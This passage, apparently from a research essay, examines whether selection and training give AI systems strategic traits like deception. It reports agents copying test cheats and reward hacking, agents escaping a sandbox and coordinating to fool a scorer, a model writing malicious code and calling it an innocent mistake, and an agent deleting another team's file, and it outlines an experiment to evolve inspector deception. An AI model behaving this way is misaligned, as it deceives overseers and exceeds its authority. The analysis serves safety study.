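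In further experiments, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see the previous work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. The share of other agents that cheated rose from 11 to 30 percent over the next three rounds. Of those with a cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. No agents were added or removed, and no model's parameters changed, so there were zero generations by Yudkowsky's method.

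Lewontin's conditions can still apply if the unit is the behaviour instead of the agent. Cheats varied, agents copied them, and approval affected how often they did so. When the record also showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance, the share of agents that copied the cheat fell from 96 to 68 percent. Harris concedes that replacing human evaluators with objective measures would not eliminate reward hacking (getting a good score by exploiting flaws in the test). Vaid's results illustrate this, because an automatic test accepted the cheats that other agents then copied.

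Imitation can make cheating common within hours, but these agents hardly passed it on to successors, which left little opportunity for cumulative selection. On a new problem within the same conversation, 70 percent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32 percent of agents that had not seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, the rates were 39 percent and 32 percent. In the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rules on the second problem.

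The agents were again able to cheat from the start. Just telling agents working alone that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests led 30 of 68 to cheat. Seeing a teammate's code may have shown agents how to cheat as well as suggested that cheating was allowed, but the agents who cheated wrote their own versions.

### The experiment that is still missing

None of these studies shows selection building a strategic trait in AI systems that lacked it. To show this, an experiment would need many generations, inherited parameters, a neutral control and evidence that the trait was absent at the start. Researchers have already met most of these requirements in separate experiments.

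Running many generations is easy if the agents are simple. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, simulated 512 users who tended to copy the AI assistants of more successful peers. In each of 2,000 generations, roughly half the users copied someone, so the population turned over about 1,000 times. In groups of 64, selfish assistants ended up with 81 to 91 percent of users. But users could choose only among three models and two attitudes, selfish or collective. Each assistant followed a strategy written in advance, so selection could change how common the strategies were but could not produce new ones.

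AI models can also inherit parameters. In *Nature-Inspired Population-Based Evolution of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025) started with ten versions of a small language model, each fine-tuned on a different subject. They averaged the adapters of successful parents, added occasional random changes and mostly kept the better offspring. After ten iterations, the most complete version of their method scored 47 percent on a reading test, compared with 30 percent for the best original model. Without the random changes it still scored 44 percent, so most of the gain came from recombining and reusing what the original models had learned, much as maize breeders combined existing gene variants.

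Making survival random reduced the score to 38.5 percent. This control still involved some selection, because models learned from the best performer and the final answers came from the top three.

Random changes can do more when they accumulate. In each round, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, made 30 copies of a language model, added random noise to all of each copy's parameters, and moved the original towards the changes that scored best. On a number puzzle, this raised the accuracy of a model with three billion parameters from 10 to 60.5 percent. However, the method averages all the copies into one parent, so it has no competing lines of descent.

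| Study | What copies inherit or imitate | Population turnovers | Neutral control | Trait at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilgrim and colleagues | Prompts | 0.9 to 2.5 | Yes | Present |
| Vallinder and Hughes | Written strategies | About 4.5 | No | Present |
| Ying and colleagues | One agent's own instructions | 0 | No | Present |
| Vaid | Teammates' visible work | 0 | Agents shown no cheat | Present in some |
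| Willis and colleagues | Choice of model and attitude | About 1,000 | No | Supplied |

Showing that a trait is absent is the hardest requirement. If a model never deceives an inspector in 3,000 independent tests, its true rate of deception under those conditions is probably below one in 1,000. But the ability could still be latent, as citrate use was in *E. coli*, so researchers would also have to try to bring it out with prompts and brief fine-tuning. Most current language models would fail this screening because they have learned about deception from human writing. It would be better to use a small model trained on filtered text, or to study a strategy for an invented game that nobody has written about.

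Researchers could then start ten populations in which deceiving the inspector earns more copies, and ten neutral populations in which parents are chosen at random. Each neutral population should replace as many models per round as the selected population it is paired with, so that both have equal time to drift. Mutations should be random changes to the parameters. Researchers could also run populations in which a language model proposes the changes, to measure how much sooner the trait appears when changes are designed. Saving every ancestor would let them replay evolution from different points, as Blount did, and remove individual changes to see which ones the trait needs. They should also change what the inspector checks, to test whether the trait is strategic.

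These experiments need not take a prohibitive amount of computing. Zhang and colleagues ran a simpler version of their method in about 1,000 seconds on one consumer graphics card. At that speed, 1,000 iterations with ten small models would take little more than a day, though larger populations and harder tests would take longer.

If the trait evolved in eight of the ten selected populations and none of the neutral ones, chance would be very unlikely to explain the difference. The saved ancestors would show whether the trait had appeared in one step or been built from parts that selection had kept. If it evolved equally often in both groups, mutation or drift would explain it better than selection. If it never appeared in ten selected populations over 1,000 generations each, the average wait for it to appear would probably exceed 3,300 generations for that trait, population size and kind of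 mutation.

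## Whether training has already given AI systems strategic traits

Training may already have given AI systems the strategic traits that would otherwise have to evolve through selection. If it has, the number of model generations has little effect on whether AI systems can deceive, and mainly affects how common deceptive systems become.

### Gradient descent compared with selection

Gradient descent changes all of a model's parameters together, in many small steps. Arthur writes one step as

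s → s − η∇L

Here, s is the list of parameters and L is the loss, a measure of the model's error. The gradient, ∇L, points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and η sets the step size.

Suppose a model has one parameter, s, its loss is (s − 3)², and the learning rate η is 0.1. If s starts at 0, the gradient is −6, so the first step moves s to 0.6. The next moves it to 1.08, and after 20 steps it is 2.97, close to 3, where the loss is lowest.

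Arthur argues that this process is cumulative selection, even though there is only one network and nothing reproduces. He replaces Lewontin's conditions with three more general ones: features vary randomly, some states persist longer than others, and the rate of variation stays below the error threshold. In a neural network, the features are the parameters, which vary partly at random because each step uses a random sample of the training data. Settings with low loss persist because their gradients are small. A small η keeps each step from undoing earlier progress. In the example, if η were 1.1, every step would overshoot and land farther from 3 than it began.

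The weak point of the comparison is the word "randomly". Arthur excludes ordinary learning from cumulative selection, since people don't learn French by uttering random sounds until French speakers respond. Gradient descent is somewhat like learning French, because the gradient indicates which way to change each parameter. In a model with n parameters, a small random step typically changes the loss by only about 1/√n as much as a gradient step of the same length, or about 1/30,000 as much for a billion parameters, and it is as likely to raise the loss as to lower it. A training run of 100,000 steps can therefore achieve far more than 100,000 rounds of blind mutation and selection, but if each model counts as one generation, the whole run adds only one.

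Training also offers a smoother path to deception than many evolving populations have. Language models first learn to predict the next word of a text, and people wrote much of that text. If a detective in a crime novel is questioning a character who has hidden a knife, a model will predict her answer better if it tracks what she knows and what the detective believes. Each improvement in this skill lowers the loss a little, and the skill also helps predict conversations in which nobody lies. In Avida, EQU evolved only when at least some simpler functions earned rewards, and text prediction similarly rewards the simpler parts of deception long before a model can deceive anyone.

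A model that can write a liar's dialogue will not necessarily lie to its users. Whether it does may depend on later training, which rewards the model for results.

### Whether reinforcement learning creates abilities

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts a problem several times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. This might only increase how often the model finds solutions it could already produce, much as selection multiplies existing variants, or it might lead to solutions the model could not produce before.

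To find out, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, gave models many attempts at each problem, before and after reinforcement learning. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt has an independent chance p of success, the chance of solving a problem within k attempts is

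1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that solves a problem in 1 percent of attempts has a 92 percent chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts.

Models trained with reinforcement learning did better than the original (base) models with one attempt per problem, but the base models did better when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. This happened in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. On one set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percent more problems within 128 attempts than its trained version. In another experiment, training raised success with one attempt from 26.1 to 42.5 percent, but lowered the share of problems solved within 256 attempts. Reinforcement learning had made the models more reliable on problems they could already solve, but less likely to solve some that they had solved only rarely.

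The base models' success reflects sound reasoning rather than lucky guesses. Yue and colleagues read the base model's correct answers to the hardest problems in a set of school mathematics questions. For 24 of the 25 problems it solved, at least one answer was soundly reasoned. The base model also assigned a high probability to the trained model's solutions, though this check covered only two problems. By contrast, a small model distilled from a stronger model's solutions solved more problems than its own base model at every number of attempts, so training can add abilities when the information comes from outside the model.

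Longer training may also add abilities. ProRL, a 2025 recipe for prolonged reinforcement learning, uses more steps and more varied tasks, and periodically resets the reference model that limits how far the trained model can drift. According to the review *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), ProRL expanded what models could solve on some difficult coding tasks and unfamiliar problems, but its gains leveled off on others.

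*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) provides a clearer case. It used a newly invented family of programming puzzles, with 742 for training and 100 for testing. The starting four-billion-parameter model solved none of them in 128 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning in stages, it solved them all.

The stages matter because ordinary reinforcement learning has nothing to reinforce when every attempt fails, as *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) explains. Yue and colleagues' training runs used eight attempts per problem. If each attempt has a one in 10,000 chance of being correct, fewer than one in 1,000 groups of eight will contain a correct solution. A curriculum that starts with easier problems can help, and so can partial credit. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) cites work in which rewards for partial progress strengthened rare behaviours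 that all-or-nothing rewards had not.

Studies from 2026 support both sides. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got wrong before reinforcement learning but solved after it. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts, and 23.5 percent of its individual attempts succeeded. If a tenth of such problems were beyond the base model, a sample of 29 would still include none of them about 5 percent of the time. But when the researchers continued training for 2,000 steps past an apparent plateau, accuracy rose from 30.0 to 40.8 percent, which they considered a modest but genuine gain in reasoning.

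*What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a test on 30 problems with 64 attempts at each. The base model solved 20 and the trained model solved 19, including none of the ten that the base model had failed to solve. The developers cancelled a planned longer run as a result. Thirty problems are too few for a general conclusion, and the developers had not tried ProRL.

By contrast, *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) found that some problems a model could not solve at the start became solvable during training. Training only on problems where all eight attempts had failed raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult tests. Presumably, penalising the failures made the model try approaches it had rarely used. Training on problems that the model already solved more often could lower pass@256, so a fall in the overall figure can hide new abilities.

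*KARL* (2026) found that reinforcement learning improved agents, which take many actions in a row instead of writing a single answer. Training raised their best score among k attempts across the whole range of k, and they solved some tasks they had previously failed. Most of the evidence that training only amplifies existing abilities comes from single-answer problems, so it may underestimate what training can add to agents.

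Qu (2026) argues in *Primitives and Paths* that the dispute has no general answer because the effect depends on what the base model can do. If the model sometimes finds a whole solution, reinforcement learning can amplify it. If it can carry out every component but cannot combine them, the difficulty is composition. If components are missing, the model has to acquire them first. Qu studied this with synthetic tasks and three small models, so it is still a hypothesis for larger ones. If correct, it would explain why a model can fail 128 times and then learn to solve a family of puzzles.

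None of these studies trained models to deceive. If Qu's scheme applies to deception, a model that can write a false report and predict what an inspector will check already has important components of deception. Rewarding the model for passing inspections would make complete deceptions more frequent if it sometimes produced them. Otherwise, the reward might have no effect unless partial deceptions also helped it pass.

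Training may give a model a new strategic trait just by teaching it when to use behaviours it already has. *Select and Improve* (2026) found that reinforcement learning can teach a model to apply different strategies it saw in pre-training to different problems. A model that saw both honest and false reports in pre-training could similarly learn to report honestly when an inspector reads the logs and falsely when nobody does.

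### Cheating by current models

AI agents already cheat, and some cheat far more often than others. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It includes a test of 20 models on ordinary tasks, which measures the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6 percent for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports the highest rates as 50.9 percent for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

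The estimates are uncertain enough that the order of the best models could easily change. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, cheated in 4.1 percent of runs, with a confidence interval from 1.2 to 7.8 percent. But uncertainty of that size cannot explain the gap between 0.8 and 62.8 percent.

Other tests show smaller differences. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran five models 475 times each on cybersecurity tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they cheated in 7.8 to 14.1 percent of runs. AISI reports no clear trend with capability in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, and infers that training methods strongly affect the rate. Anthropic cautions that a model may look better in its own audits only because the testers did not find the situation that would make it misbehave.

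An AI system can cheat without being strategic. In one of Gray Swan's scenarios, an agent had to free up space in a shared file store, and it deleted a large file that another team was still using. This overstepped its task but did not require it to anticipate what anyone would believe. AISI likewise uses "cheating" without implying an intent to deceive.

Some incidents do involve strategy. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test escaped from their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face. Faisal reports that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board as they looked for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer. In a UK test that Semafor described in August, Anthropic's Claude Mythos wrote malicious code and created fake accounts to urge a human developer to add it to a project. It then told people that the code was an innocent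 mistake. The testers had asked for offensive cyber operations, so the attack is weak evidence of what the model would do unprompted. But the plan was strategic, because it depended on what other people believed and included a false explanation for them. One incident does not show how reliably the model would repeat this behaviour under other conditions.

Deception by AI agents still has limits. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 25 cases in which an agent both exceeded its authority and deceived someone. In five of these, the agent took steps that might have fooled a user even on closer review. No agent took effective steps to disable monitoring or erase the evidence from its logs.

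### What selection can do with these differences

Because models already differ in how often they cheat, one-step selection can change the average cheating rate without any new trait appearing. Suppose customers at first divide their work equally between a model that cheats in 0.8 percent of runs and one that cheats in 62.8 percent. The average rate is then 31.8 percent. If cheating makes more tasks look finished and gives the second model a 20 percent advantage in each round of copying, the average will rise to 54 percent after ten rounds. If customers notice the cheating and the more honest model gets the same advantage instead, the average will fall to 9 percent.

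This calculation assumes that copies keep the original's rate, which is reasonable for exact copies of a file but less so for successive releases. In Gray Swan's test, Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1 percent of runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1 percent. If that difference is real, changes in training between two releases can matter as much as several rounds of market selection. These changes enter the Price equation through the transmission term.

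Training that rewards popularity can also make a model more dishonest. In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), El and Zou trained language models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. A 6.3 percent gain in sales came with a 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing, and a 7.5 percent gain in social media engagement came with 189 percent more disinformation, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. The models must have produced some falsehoods before this training, since a percentage increase requires a starting rate above zero. The experiment therefore shows that reward made dishonesty more frequent, but not that it created the ability to deceive.

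### Whether selection requires real deception

Boudry objects that language models show "merely the appearance of deception", just as a model that professes undying love shows only the appearance of romance. On this view, a model that misleads an inspector is in effect continuing a familiar kind of story from human writing and has no interest of its own at stake. He accepts that a convincing imitation of deceptive people could still be worrying.

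Boudry does not require conscious intent. When a moth's wing markings fool predators, neither the moth nor its genes are aware of the deception. He still attributes an interest to the genes because how common they become depends on whether the deception works.

An interest of this kind consists of the effects of selection, so selection cannot require it in advance. Suppose a mutation gives a moth markings that happen to look like an owl's eyes. The markings can frighten off a bird even though no earlier moth has benefited from them. If the moth's offspring inherit the markings and survive more often, the gene spreads. Similarly, a model might learn to give false reports by imitating fiction, and then spread because users prefer those reports. Selection requires only that a behaviour recur in copies and affect how many copies there are. The Price equation has no term for why an individual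 behaves as it does.

Boudry's distinction is more useful for predicting what a model will do in new circumstances. A system with a lasting drive to survive should look for another way to deceive when the first one fails, while a model playing a part may stop deceiving when its instructions no longer suggest that part. Suppose a model lies only when its instructions describe a ruthless salesperson, and then in 60 percent of runs. If 5 percent of its runs have such instructions, it lies in 3 percent of all runs. Even if lying doubled a run's reward, the model's average reward would rise by only 3 percent, so selection for lying would be weak.

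### How widely trained dispositions apply

The strength of selection on deception thus depends partly on whether a disposition learned in one setting carries over to others. Faisal cites an Anthropic study from August 2026 in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehaviour. Such a disposition would pass to every copy of a model because it is stored in the parameters. Agents in Vaid's experiments also cheated on a new problem after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, but their parameters did not change, so copies of the model would not inherit the habit.

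Good behaviour can also carry over to new situations. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas. The models' misbehaviour then fell to about zero on a test in which they faced fictional dilemmas themselves. Training on cases that closely resembled the test also improved the test score, but not the results of separate audits.

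Broad effects like the first one may be unusual. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Anthropic's Jack Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

Developers who try to breed honest models by repeatedly keeping the one that cheats least on the same 25 scenarios may therefore get a model that is honest only in situations like those. They could check by selecting on 15 scenarios and holding back the other ten. If cheating fell from 20 to 2 percent on the 15 but only from 20 to 18 percent on the ten, most of the improvement would be specific to the scenarios used for selection.
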